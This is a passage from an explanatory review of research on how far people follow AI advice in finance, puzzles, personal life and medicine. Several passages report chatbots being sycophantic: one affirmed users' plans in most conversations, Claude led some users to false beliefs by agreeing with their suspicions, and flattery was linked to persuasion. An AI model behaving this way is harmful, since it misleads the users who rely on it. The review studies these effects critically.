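*Ненавидите нейросети?*, a Russian news article (Antipov, 2026), describes the procedure. Participants first said whether they would rather take financial advice from a human or an AI. They then studied some investment options and made a provisional decision. Next they received a recommendation from a randomly assigned human or AI adviser and could change the amount they invested. They could win or lose real money. Participants went through 32 rounds of investing in one of the two experiments on the poster and 26 in the other.

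Random assignment was necessary to learn how people who did not want AI advice would respond to it. If participants had picked their own adviser, those who received AI advice would mostly have been people who liked the idea.

Musso and Kappes measured the effect with the weight of advice, here the fraction of the gap between people's first amount and the recommended one that they closed. Suppose someone with $100 first invests $40, the adviser recommends $80, and the person then invests $57. The weight is 17/40, or about 0.43, which was also the average per round on the poster. According to CNET Japan's *投資の助言、「AIより人から聞きたい」が多数 でも「受け入れる度合い」は同じ*, the published study also calculated how much people took the advice from the difference between their first and final decisions.

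The measure needs adapting for more complicated choices. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), participants divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven investment products, saw an AI's recommendation and could then revise their choice. Because a person could move some amounts toward the advice and others away from it, the researchers measured both whether the revision as a whole moved toward the recommendation and how much of the suggested change people made.

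### How much weight is sensible

An average weight of 0.43 is slightly above the roughly one-third typical for human advisers in older research. That isn't a sign of surrender, because combining two opinions is usually more accurate than relying on one, as their errors partly cancel out.

A simplified model shows how much advice is worth taking. Assume that the person and the adviser both estimate the best amount to invest, that neither leans consistently too high or too low, and that their errors are independent. Let *r* be the size of the adviser's typical error divided by the person's own. If the person gives the advice a weight of *w*, the expected squared error, as a multiple of what it would be without advice, is

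(1 − *w*)² + *w*²*r*²

When the person and the adviser are equally accurate (*r* = 1), the best weight on the advice is 0.5, which halves the squared error. A weight of 0.43 reduces it to 0.51 of its original size. At that weight, the advice helps on average as long as the adviser's typical error is less than about 1.9 times the person's own.

The model simplifies real investment decisions, where the best amount depends partly on how much risk a person wants to take. It also fails if the advice is biased, for instance because the adviser earns a commission. Still, it shows why moving 43 percent of the way toward a recommendation from an unfamiliar person or machine can be reasonable.

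We don't know whether following the AI's advice was reasonable in these experiments because, as Antipov notes, the researchers did not test how accurate or profitable its recommendations were. In *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, a conference abstract on the two earlier experiments, Musso (2024) concluded that AI could improve financial judgment even among people averse to it. The experiments support the weaker claim that AI can change such people's financial decisions, for better or worse.

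Finding "no difference" between the two advisers does not rule out a small difference, which a small experiment can easily miss. If people's average weights had a standard deviation of 0.25 and half the participants had each kind of adviser, the experiment with 138 people could estimate the difference only to within about 0.08 either way, and the one with 578 people to within about 0.04. Finding the same result three times makes a large difference unlikely, but people could still have a modest preference for one source.

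### How strong the preference was

The word "dislike" in the university's title overstates the poster's figures. Participants rated their preference from 0 (strongly prefer an AI adviser) to 100 (strongly prefer a human), with 50 meaning indifference. The average in the first experiment was 56.78, which Musso and Kappes called a slight preference for human advice. Someone who thinks well of AI but slightly better of human advisers would also score above 50. Ракурс's *Неприязнь до штучного інтелекту не зменшує його впливу на людей*, a Ukrainian summary of the announcement, describes most participants as expressing antipathy to AI.

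People tend to prefer human advice, though how strongly varies by subject. In *Me vs. the machine?*, Osborne and Bailey (2025) used a similar scale with 283 people, whose preference for human advice averaged 62.87 across ten topics. The preference was strongest for dating and relationships. They leaned toward AI only on technology and software, where the average was 46.08.

Musso and Kappes also found an exception to their main result: people who strongly preferred human advisers gave human advice more weight than AI advice, and people who strongly preferred AI did the opposite. These effects can cancel out, so that the overall average shows no difference between advisers. The poster's results support the university's title for people with mild preferences, but much less clearly for people who strongly dislike AI.

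One of the three published experiments looked at trust separately. According to Antipov, people who trusted AI less were more likely to want a human adviser, but they were no less receptive to the AI's recommendations.

### Choosing an adviser and judging the advice

Musso and Kappes use a comparison with learning to explain why people can be influenced by advice from a source they don't prefer. A person may prefer watching videos to reading but learn more from a text, because enjoying a method and benefiting from it depend on different things. Similarly, they argue, people may dislike AI for reasons that have little to do with whether a particular recommendation looks useful.

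Other research also suggests that people judge the adviser and the advice separately. In *People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice*, a set of studies from 2023, participants rated an adviser as less competent when they knew it was an AI, but there was no evidence that they rated its advice lower.

The same split appeared when money was at stake. *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) reports three experiments in which 1,176 people received investment recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional. People followed ChatGPT's more often and were more satisfied with them. Yet when participants in one experiment could choose their adviser, most chose the professional. The researchers attribute this to people being unsure what AI can do until they see its recommendations.

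If that is right, experiments that ask people to imagine advice should find more resistance than experiments that actually give it. The University of Auckland's *Do people trust AI on financial decisions?* (2024) fits this pattern. It describes a study in which 3,600 people in the United States imagined getting stock market advice and were less likely to follow it when AI was involved. But the studies differ in other ways, including the advice and the AI systems people knew at the time, so this is only one possible reason for the conflicting results.

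People can also prefer an AI adviser without its advice having more effect on what they do. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants decided on a donation after discussing it with a chatbot or another person, or after receiving no advice. They judged the chatbots to be more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic. Their donations did not differ between the three conditions. Whether people say they favor an AI or a human, their opinion of the adviser is a poor guide to how much the advice will change what they do.

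Preferences still affect whether people seek advice from an AI at all. In *Robo-investment aversion*, a study from 2020, people chose human over computer advice about stocks in 57.3 percent of cases, although the researchers had told them that the two performed similarly. If people then gave both kinds of advice equal weight, the computer would have about three quarters as much influence as the human advisers, because fewer people would hear from it. Musso and Kappes removed this effect by assigning the advisers, so their main result is about people who have already received a recommendation. Dislike of AI may well reduce its influence earlier, when people choose an adviser.

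Outside the laboratory, the choice is often between an AI and no adviser. Antipov mentions that AI could help people who can't afford a professional. This may partly explain why people in Britain and the United States are using AI more while growing more negative about it, which Kappes calls a paradox. Kappes notes that the contrast is sharpest among young people, who dislike AI more and use it more than older people do. A student who would rather talk to a financial adviser but can't afford one can reasonably dislike AI and still use it.

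### Why trust mattered more in the Wharton study

In the first Wharton experiment, people who trusted AI more were much more likely to follow its wrong answers. The investment experiment that examined trust found no such relation. Several differences between the studies could explain this.

Musso and Kappes made everyone decide on an amount before seeing any advice. The Wharton participants could open the chat straight away, and those with high trust may have opened it without attempting the puzzle, while distrustful people solved it first and then compared answers. Deciding first gives trusting people something to compare the advice with too, which would shrink the difference between the groups.

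Choice could also matter because someone who distrusts a chatbot but consults it anyway may mainly want to check an answer, and will reject the reply if it differs. The low-trust participants counted in the Wharton follow rate include many such people, whereas the investment participants received advice whether they wanted it or not.

Distrust is also more useful on a puzzle than with investment advice. A suspicious person can redo the arithmetic for the bat and the ball and find that 10 cents is wrong, but nobody can check an investment recommendation this way before the outcome is known. A person who doubts a recommendation can also compromise by moving part of the way toward it, while on a puzzle with one right answer they have to either accept or reject the reply.

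The Wharton result covered only wrong answers, while the investment result covered recommendations in general. Trusting and distrustful people might take good advice equally often and still differ in how often they take bad advice. The Wharton participants also rated their trust only after the puzzles, which could explain part of the association.

The recorded first decision and the difficulty of checking seem the most likely causes, but these studies can't separate them. A direct test would measure trust beforehand, give everyone the same puzzles and chatbot answers, and require only half the participants to answer first.

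### Good and bad advice from humans and AI

A German experiment compared good and bad advice, which Musso and Kappes did not do. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two virtual index funds. One fund paid more than the other in every possible outcome, so the right choice did not depend on anyone's appetite for risk.

The experiment had about 3,700 participants, according to Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026). When a chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share of people choosing correctly fell from 64 to 34 percent. When it promoted the better fund, the share rose by more than 20 percentage points.

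The gain was smaller than the loss because only 36 percent of people were choosing wrongly to begin with. Good advice corrected more than half of those errors, on balance, and bad advice reversed nearly half of the correct choices, so the chatbot was only slightly more persuasive when it was right.

The break-even formula used for the Wharton puzzles makes the same point. A chatbot that promoted the better fund some of the time would need to do so in a little under 60 percent of cases to leave people no worse off:

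30 / (30 + 20) = 60 percent

If people had been equally open to good and bad advice, the break-even point would have been 64 percent, the rate at which they chose correctly without the AI's influence. Their ability to tell good advice from bad lowered it by only a few points. In the first Wharton experiment, this ability lowered the break-even point by about 10 points, from 46 to 36 percent.

Greubel and colleagues also presented one chatbot as a bank's own AI and disclosed that the bank had a financial interest in the choice. This did not measurably reduce the chatbot's influence. Like the warning labels on sycophantic chatbots, the disclosure gave people a reason for caution but no information about which fund was better.

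Human advisers with a financial incentive to persuade also moved people toward the fund they promoted, but significantly less than the chatbot did. Guhling said in a University of Bayreuth release (2026) that this held for both good and bad advice. Jones and colleagues had also found people more willing to trust chatbots than humans on reasoning questions, while Musso and Kappes found the two about equal.

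An AI can have more influence than a human because people trust the source more or because it makes a better case. Cheung's chat records support the second explanation. The chatbots shared more facts than the human advisers, stated their opinions more often and gave more justification for their recommendations. A human who wrote equally full and fluent replies might be just as persuasive. Researchers would have to show people identical advice and change only the name of the adviser to isolate the effect of the source.

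The same comparison would be easy to add to the Wharton experiments. Some participants could receive the planted wrong answers, word for word, from what they believed was a human tutor. If they also followed the tutor about 80 percent of the time, the high follow rate would reflect how people treat any confident answer to a tricky puzzle. If they followed the tutor much less often, that would be good evidence that people trust an answer more because it comes from an AI.

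## Acting on chatbot advice in personal life and in medicine

The investment experiments used real money, but nobody's health, job or marriage depended on the result. Shaw and Nave acknowledge a similar limit to their puzzles. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, came closer to everyday life by letting people discuss their own problems with a chatbot and asking them weeks later what they had done. About three quarters said they had followed the advice, according to *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025).

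### Personal advice, two to three weeks later

The trial began in July 2025 with 2,302 people, broadly representative of adults in the UK. Each person chose health, careers or relationships as a topic and answered some questions about it. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of nine versions of a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. In eight versions, the chatbot discussed the person's problem. These versions differed in whether the chatbot's instructions stressed safety, whether they asked for concrete advice, and whether it had the person's background and questionnaire answers. In the ninth, the control, people talked about a hobby or interest.

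About 95 percent of participants returned two to three weeks later. Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6 percent said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5 percent of those who had talked about hobbies. Giving the chatbot personal information raised the share from 73.6 to 77.7 percent. The instructions about safety and concrete advice made no reliable difference.

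People who reported the most serious problems followed the advice least often, but 62 percent of them still did. The researchers also had a language model rate how consequential the main piece of advice was, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take to carry out. More than 60 percent of people followed even the advice with the highest stakes. Luettgau and colleagues see this as a possible danger because people did not seem to rely on the chatbot less when a mistake would have worse consequences.

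That would be a problem if the advice got worse as the stakes rose, but the researchers found no sign that it did. A person with a serious illness who follows a suggestion to see a doctor is also acting sensibly.

### Following advice and following wrong advice

The trial measured how often people follow a chatbot's advice in general, and the researchers took care that the advice was not harmful. A second language model checked each of GPT-4o's replies, and GPT-4o rewrote any that the second model flagged. When the researchers reviewed the flagged replies afterwards, they judged that 0.09 percent of all replies might have been harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one of these.

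The 75.6 percent is therefore hard to compare with the 79.8 percent in the first Wharton experiment, which covered only wrong answers. It is more comparable to the 92.7 percent of correct answers that people followed there, although personal advice has no agreed set of correct answers. Even professionals struggled to agree on which advice was bad. To build the filter, the researchers had clinicians, career coaches and relationship counselors rate sample replies for harm. Their agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.35, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

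Participants also reported for themselves whether they had followed the advice. Someone who tried one suggestion out of ten could truthfully say yes, and some may have said yes because they thought the researchers hoped to hear it. In the hobby group, 59.5 percent said they had followed the advice, which suggests that people said yes easily.

The trial did not include people who had a personal problem but no chatbot, so it can't show how many participants would have done the same things anyway. Someone who already planned to apologize to a sister would count as following the chatbot's advice if it recommended apologizing. People were somewhat more likely to follow advice they had found surprising, which suggests that the chatbot was not mostly repeating their own plans. But the researchers did not control how surprising the advice was, so other differences between people could explain this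 result.

The donation experiment by Maier, Cheung and colleagues did have a group without advice. Participants chose to give a malaria charity an average of £25.80 of a £97 lottery prize after talking to a chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 after talking to nobody. These differences were small enough to be due to chance.

The chat records suggest that the conversations changed so little because the model mostly approved of what people already planned to do. People can follow such advice at a very high rate without changing their behavior. When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation with participants, it suggested an average of only £36.70, almost the same as human advisers did. It affirmed what the person was doing in 87 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for human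 advisers.

### No lasting gain in well-being

Luettgau and colleagues combined several questionnaires on mood, sleep, anxiety and social life into a single well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored slightly lower than those who had talked about hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up.

People who followed the advice felt better at the follow-up than people who ignored it. But the same was true in the hobby group, where the gap was if anything larger. A likely explanation is that people who are ready to make changes both act on suggestions and feel better over the following weeks.

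About 6 to 8 percent of people got noticeably worse on short tests for depression and anxiety, whichever conversation they had, so the averages do not seem to miss a group that was harmed. These results apply to one short conversation with a filtered chatbot, and the researchers caution against extending them to vulnerable people who talk to one for months.

### Patients who asked a chatbot before seeing a doctor

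In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) report a field experiment at a large public hospital in China. They randomly offered some patients a chatbot before their appointments and followed more than 10,000 outpatient visits, using medical records to avoid the problem of self-reports.

When the chatbot mentioned antibiotics, it added a caution 87.6 percent of the time, and when it mentioned traditional Chinese medicine, it did so 90.8 percent of the time. But it recommended diagnostic tests without any caution 94.5 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this difference to the developers' fear of legal liability, since a company is more likely to be sued over a drug than over an unnecessary test.

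Patients who were offered the chatbot left with a prescription less often, by 4.6 percentage points from a baseline of 87 percent. They had tests more often, by 2.7 points from a baseline of 23 percent. Only 17 percent of them used it, so the effect on actual users was much larger. The calculation is the same as for the harm per consultation in the Wharton experiment:

- Prescriptions: 4.6 / 0.17 ≈ 27 points fewer
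- Tests: 2.7 / 0.17 ≈ 16 points more

This is good evidence that chatbot advice can change what happens to people, even when a professional makes the final decision. The effect was concentrated among physicians who described themselves as open to patients' views and was small among those who emphasized their own authority.

It is unclear whether the patients were better off. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics too freely, so fewer prescriptions may have been an improvement. Patients with chatbot access were also no more likely to return to the hospital within two weeks. But some may have gone without a drug they needed. In surveys, patients with access were less satisfied with the visit and less inclined to follow the doctor's advice.

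### Physicians and planted errors

Researchers can also study wrong advice directly in medicine, because they can write cases with known diagnoses. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, did this with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to instruct them and how to evaluate their output critically.

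Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, generated by GPT-4o, as well as their usual reference sources. Half the physicians received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, most physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

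Physicians then graded the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. The reasoning score covered the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| | Unchanged advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

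The averages appear to cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If those errors did not lower accuracy on the other three, the gap in correct diagnoses on the faulty cases was about twice the average gap, or 29 points using the raw percentages and 37 using the adjusted difference. In the first Wharton experiment, accuracy was 39.5 points lower when the advice was faulty than when it was accurate. Trained physicians seem to have depended on the quality of the advice roughly as much as the Wharton participants did, although the tasks were too different for a close comparison.

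Qazi and colleagues conclude that erroneous recommendations degrade physicians' performance, but the trial can't quite establish this because it had no group working without ChatGPT. Physicians who received faulty advice did worse than those who received good advice, and part of that gap must come from missing the help of a correct recommendation, not from being harmed by a wrong one. The Wharton experiment could separate these effects because it included an unaided group, and lost help made up nearly two thirds of the gap there.

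We also can't tell from the trial whether the 20-hour course helped, since everyone had taken it. But the trial does show that the quality of the advice still matters when the people receiving it have a medical degree and have taken a course in evaluating AI.

### How much expertise helps

A mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues compared radiologists with different amounts of experience. The radiologists first saw a run of correct suggestions from a supposed AI system, meant to make it look credible. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, wrong suggestions then sharply reduced accuracy at every level of experience, but accuracy fell the least among the most experienced radiologists.

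In both of these studies, the researchers made up the errors. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied a system's own mistakes. They gave 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches medical texts and cites its sources, and could change their own.

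The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. Using CORA, they corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 correct ones to wrong ones. In the 48 cases where a physician had been right and CORA was wrong, the physician gave up the correct answer 17 times, or 35 percent of the time.

The Wharton results allow a rough comparison. Working alone, people would have answered 46 of every 100 questions correctly. When they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they answered about 27 fewer correctly, a drop of 59 percent. The physicians were harder to mislead, perhaps because of their expertise. But they had also committed to an answer before seeing CORA's, and could inspect its sources.

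The physicians' independence also led them to reject correct advice, and on these questions they lost more by trusting CORA too little than by trusting it too much. The published counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5 percent, so a physician who copied every answer would have scored about 5 percentage points higher than the average physician. Physicians who started with a wrong answer failed to adopt CORA's correct one in 61 of 171 cases. They saved only 31 correct answers by standing firm when CORA was wrong.

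That does not make copying the chatbot's advice good medical practice. The questions came from existing test sets, and the count weights all mistakes equally, though missing a melanoma matters far more than misclassifying a rash.

### Citations, lists and warning lights

The physicians in the dermatology study also judged whether CORA's sources supported its answer. When CORA was wrong, they abandoned a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one source supported CORA, and in 2 of the 25 where they thought none did. The physicians were therefore checking the evidence, but they were still misled when a source looked relevant and CORA's conclusion was wrong. The numbers are small, and a physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously.

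The format of the advice may also matter. In the radiology study *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians who saw a list of possible diagnoses went along with a wrong first suggestion 63 to 80 percent of the time, depending on whether the explanation was correct. With the model's standard output, the figures were 25 and 31 percent. The list may have made the model look thorough instead of encouraging doubt. But the model may have erred on different cases in each format, so the gap may partly reflect how plausible the wrong diagnoses were.

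*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial, tested a way to help physicians spot the errors. It followed the design of the Pakistani trial, with 72 physicians trained in AI, ChatGPT-5.1, and errors in three of six cases. Half the physicians saw only ChatGPT's recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and a traffic light and numerical rating for each case. The ratings were averaged from three language models of different families.

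Physicians given the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Villavicencio and colleagues had found no such benefit from showing laypeople a model's uncertainty. This may be because their displays relied on the model's uncertainty about its own answer, while the traffic light used a second opinion from other models. The traffic light also showed people which answers to doubt, as the more successful warnings in earlier research had.

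The planted errors may have been easier for the traffic light to detect than ChatGPT's own mistakes. If ChatGPT would normally get a case right, other models probably would too, and they could recognize a planted error. When a case is hard enough that ChatGPT gets it wrong unprompted, the other models may make the same mistake, and the light would then turn green for a wrong diagnosis.

### Regret in the conversation logs

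No ethics board would let researchers give people harmful personal advice, but a chatbot company can look for such advice in past conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, the consumer chatbot of the AI company Anthropic. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. To protect privacy, the company's own models read and classified the conversations.

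The researchers looked for what they call disempowerment, in which a conversation leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their values. Because a transcript rarely reveals a person's values, they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. The potential for false beliefs is severe, for example, when a chatbot confirms a user's delusion. For values and actions, they measured something closer to deference, which was how far users let Claude decide what was right, or let it make their decisions and write their personal messages.

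| Share of all conversations | Moderate or severe potential | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | 0.48% | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Borrowed value judgments | 0.53% | about 0.05% | none found |
| Actions against one's values | 0.88% | about 0.02% | 0.018% |

The first column is the paper's counts divided by 1.5 million. Severe "authority projection", in which users treat Claude as a master or a divine authority, was also rare, occurring in about 1 in 3,900 conversations according to Anthropic's summary of the research.

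These rates are low partly because people use Claude for many things besides advice. About 40 percent of the conversations involved software development, where the problem hardly arises. Among conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8 percent had moderate or severe potential.

The last column comes closest to showing people acting on bad advice. It corresponds to roughly 720 conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and 270 in which they seemed to have acted against their own values. Some users in the first group ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Users in the second group typically sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back to say that they regretted it or that it hadn't sounded like them.

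Claude most often led users to false beliefs by agreeing with something they already suspected. It seldom invented facts, and few of these cases resemble a wrong answer to a puzzle. Users usually asked for the verdict or the script themselves and rarely pushed back.

### What a log leaves out

The 0.018 percent comes from chat logs, whereas the British researchers got their 75.6 percent by going back to people and asking. A log usually ends when the user has what they came for, and it records what they do next only if they return to the same conversation and mention it. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't show that people hardly ever act on what a chatbot tells them.

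Even among the 13,172 conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted action, only about 2 percent contained signs that it had happened. Some of the other users presumably sent the messages and never mentioned it, or were happy with the result. Others may have done nothing. The logs don't show which of these happened, and the researchers examined each conversation separately, so they could not check a user's later ones.

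For this reason, Sharma and colleagues consider their figures a likely lower bound, but classification errors make that less certain. If the model wrongly flagged signs of regretted action in 1 percent of those 13,172 conversations, its mistakes would account for about half of the 270 cases. The classifiers agreed well with human ratings, but the researchers warn against treating the rates as precise. The classifier for authority projection, for instance, also picked up users who made Claude call them "Master".

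Chat logs also lack a comparison group. Someone who ends a relationship after Claude calls their partner toxic might have left anyway. Estimating how often Claude changed the decision would require an experiment with random assignment.

User ratings don't reliably show which conversations were harmful. In a separate sample of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were below average when there were signs that people had acted against their values. But people who seemed to have adopted a false belief still rated their conversations more highly than average, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

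## Surrender, sensible trust or an old bias

The experiments show how often people follow a wrong answer, but researchers have to infer why, as they do with chat logs. Shaw and Nave believe people stop reasoning and adopt the AI's answer in place of their own. But the participants may have had good reason to trust the chatbot, or they may have treated it as people treat any confident adviser or automated aid.

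### System 3 and the routes to an answer

Shaw and Nave call their explanation Tri-System Theory. Older accounts of intuition (System 1) and deliberation (System 2) assume that all thinking happens in the brain. Shaw and Nave add a System 3 outside the brain, which they define by four properties. It is automated, and it is external because it runs on computers. It is data-driven, so its answers reflect the gaps and biases in its training data. It is also dynamic, meaning it responds to what people ask.

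They then describe six routes from a question to an answer:

| Route | What the person does |
|---|---|
| Intuition | Gives the first answer that comes to mind |
| Deliberation | Notices a conflict or feels unsure, then works through the problem |
| Offloading | Keeps reasoning, and uses the AI's output as part of that reasoning |
| Surrender | Thinks briefly, asks the AI and adopts its answer without checking |
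| Autopilot | Passes the question to the AI and gives its answer without thinking at all |
| Hybrid routes | Combines these, for example by checking the AI's answer before adopting it |

On the bat-and-ball problem, someone offloading might set up the equation and ask the chatbot to solve it, while someone surrendering would paste in the whole problem and enter whatever answer it gave.

Shaw and Nave define surrender as a tendency to defer "judgment, effort, and responsibility" to the AI's output, especially when that output is fluent and confident. They distinguish this from offloading, such as using a calculator or navigating by GPS. The difference is whether the person keeps evaluating the result, which nobody can observe directly.

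### Inferring a thought from an answer

To measure surrender, Shaw and Nave sorted the trials in which someone consulted the faulty chatbot according to the answer the person submitted. Following the chatbot's wrong answer counted as surrender, rejecting it and solving the puzzle counted as offloading, and rejecting it but answering incorrectly counted as a failed override. Across the three experiments, 73.2 percent of these trials were surrender, 19.7 percent were offloading and 7.1 percent were failed overrides.

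These labels don't fit the definitions very well. Suppose someone uses a faulty calculator for one multiplication in a longer problem and writes down the wrong product. This is offloading by Shaw and Nave's definition, but their measure would count it as surrender. Their measure also counts it as offloading when a person rejects the chatbot's answer and solves the puzzle alone, although the chatbot did none of the work behind their answer.

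A larger problem is that people can think carefully about a wrong answer and still accept it. Two invented accounts of the first experiment show how little the answers reveal:

- In 72.5 percent of consultations, the person copies the reply. In the rest, the person ignores it and works alone, solving 73.5 percent of the puzzles and otherwise falling for the tempting answer.
- Nobody copies. Everyone reads the chatbot's explanation and looks for a mistake. They find one in 20.2 percent of the wrong answers, and wrongly think they have found one in 7.3 percent of the correct answers.

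Both accounts produce the rates that Shaw and Nave observed, with participants following 92.7 percent of correct answers and 79.8 percent of wrong ones. Surrender is common in the first account and absent from the second.

Shaw and Nave also treat the gap in accuracy as a signature of surrender. Across the pooled experiments, the odds of a correct answer were about 16 times as high when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong, and the gap widened as people used the chatbot more. But anyone who relies on a source will do well when it is right and badly when it is wrong, whatever their reason for relying on it. Students who used a textbook with some misprinted solutions would show the same pattern.

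Differences between people don't settle the matter either. In the pooled data, a person who scored one standard deviation higher on trust in AI had 4.36 times the odds of accepting a wrong answer rather than rejecting it and solving the puzzle. That could be because trusting people stop thinking, or because they have had good experiences with chatbots.

The third experiment provides better evidence of poor scrutiny. With payment and feedback, participants rejected the wrong answer and solved the puzzle on 37.1 percent of the trials on which they consulted the faulty chatbot, about 19 percentage points more than under ordinary conditions. People under ordinary conditions therefore seem to have accepted an error they could have caught with more effort or more suspicion on roughly one in five of these trials.

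Shaw and Nave expected surrender to show up in shorter justifications, but participants typed only an answer. Response times and chat messages could also help show what people were thinking, but the paper's main text reports no results on either. Someone who asked the chatbot whether 5 cents was correct was checking an answer, while someone who pasted in the puzzle and submitted the reply two seconds later probably was not.

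### Trusting a chatbot with a good record

The participants may have followed the chatbot because, on what they knew, it was likely to be right. Suppose someone has asked a chatbot ten questions in the past and found nine of the answers correct. In the experiment, they get three more correct answers and three wrong ones, and they learn which were which. If they give all 16 answers equal weight, they should expect the next one to be right

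(9 + 3) / (10 + 6) = 12 / 16 = 75 percent

of the time. People working alone solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles in the first experiment, so for an average participant, copying the chatbot would still be the better bet. Even if all six answers had been wrong, the estimate would be 9/16, or 56 percent. And participants in the first experiment did not learn which answers were wrong, so those who couldn't tell had no reason to lower their estimate from 90 percent at all.

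The example depends on how closely the person's earlier questions resembled the puzzles. A chatbot that is good at recipes and emails may be bad at trick questions. If each earlier answer counts for half as much, the estimate is 68 percent after three errors in six and 41 percent after six errors in six, which is slightly below what people achieve alone.

This kind of counting comes surprisingly close to what students did in the first two experiments by Jones and colleagues, in which a chatbot built up a record over four questions before a fifth. The second column of the table assumes the same nine correct answers out of ten beforehand:

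| Chatbot's record on four questions | Expected accuracy if people see the record | Followed on the fifth, with feedback | Followed on the fifth, without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| All right | 13/14 = 93% | 95% | 90% |
| Two right | 11/14 = 79% | 80% | 88% |
| All wrong | 9/14 = 64% | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, the students had nothing to add to the count, so their estimate would stay at 90 percent. Their actual behavior was also close to this.

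Much of this closeness must be luck. The starting record is only an illustration, and each group in the feedback experiment had about 40 students. Besides, with two options to choose from, a student who thinks the chatbot is right 79 percent of the time should follow it on every question, rather than on 79 percent of them, except when surer of their own answer. Still, people who trust a source sensibly should rely on it heavily at first and less as they see errors, and the students did so.

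They also had good reason to want help. Jones and colleagues chose questions that people find hard. In a trial with 90 other students, the average score was 47 percent, slightly worse than chance, and the average confidence was 64.3 percent.

In a later experiment, a good record made the chatbot more persuasive, but the effect was not detectably larger than it was for a one-line hint. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may simply learn how reliable a cue is, as they might with any signal. Of the strategies they examined in the conversations, flattery had the strongest association with persuading people, which fits sensible trust less well because a compliment is no evidence that an answer is right. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so they can't tell whether it made the chatbot more persuasive.

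### Reasons to check anyway

A chatbot's good record justifies following it only when a person has nothing better to go on. When the two independently reach different answers and one is right, the person should keep their own answer if they are surer of it than of the chatbot. For example, if they expect the chatbot to be right 75 percent of the time, they should follow it over a hunch, but usually not over their own calculation.

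People can check the answers to many of the puzzles within seconds. Anyone who reads that the ball costs 10 cents can add the prices of the bat and the ball and see that the total is too high, even if the chatbot is usually right.

Whether checking the chatbot's answers is worth the effort depends on the reward for a correct answer. In the first experiment, participants earned nothing extra for one. In the third, the treated group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry. Leaving the lottery aside, checking an answer that a participant believes is 90 percent likely to be right gains an average of 2 cents, if the check always finds and corrects an error. At ten seconds per check, that comes to $7.20 an hour. If the chatbot is right only half the time, as it actually was, the gain is 10 cents per check, or $36 an hour. A participant who trusted the chatbot at first could therefore reasonably have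 skipped the arithmetic, but had good reason to start checking once the errors appeared.

Shaw and Nave argue that if people defer to an AI mainly because they think it is accurate, they should defer less once feedback shows them its mistakes. Participants who received payment and feedback did defer less, but they still followed 57.9 percent of the wrong answers in the pooled analysis, and Shaw and Nave conclude that surrender persists.

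The argument is weaker than it looks because trust based on accuracy should decline gradually. On the count above, a participant who has seen three errors in six should still expect the chatbot to be right 75 percent of the time, while the treated group solved only 64.2 percent of the puzzles on its own. To test the explanation properly, Shaw and Nave would have needed to predict how far sensible trust should fall and compare that with the result.

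Another comparison is harder to explain as sensible trust. The treated participants solved 64.2 percent of the puzzles on which they had no chatbot, but only 37.1 percent of those on which they consulted the faulty one. If the two sets of puzzles were equally hard for them, then out of every 100 puzzles on which they consulted it, they missed about 27 that they would otherwise have solved, even with money at stake. People may have consulted the chatbot on the puzzles they found hardest, which would explain part of the gap. The rest suggests that people check a chatbot's answer less carefully than they would work on the puzzle themselves.

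Shaw and Nave write that surrender "is not inherently irrational" and that deferring to a statistically superior system may even be the best choice. They define surrender as accepting an answer without scrutinizing it. A person can have excellent grounds for doing that, so the same decision can be both surrender and sensible trust. Most press reports used the word "surrender" as a criticism, although the definition does not imply one.

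### What is new about surrender

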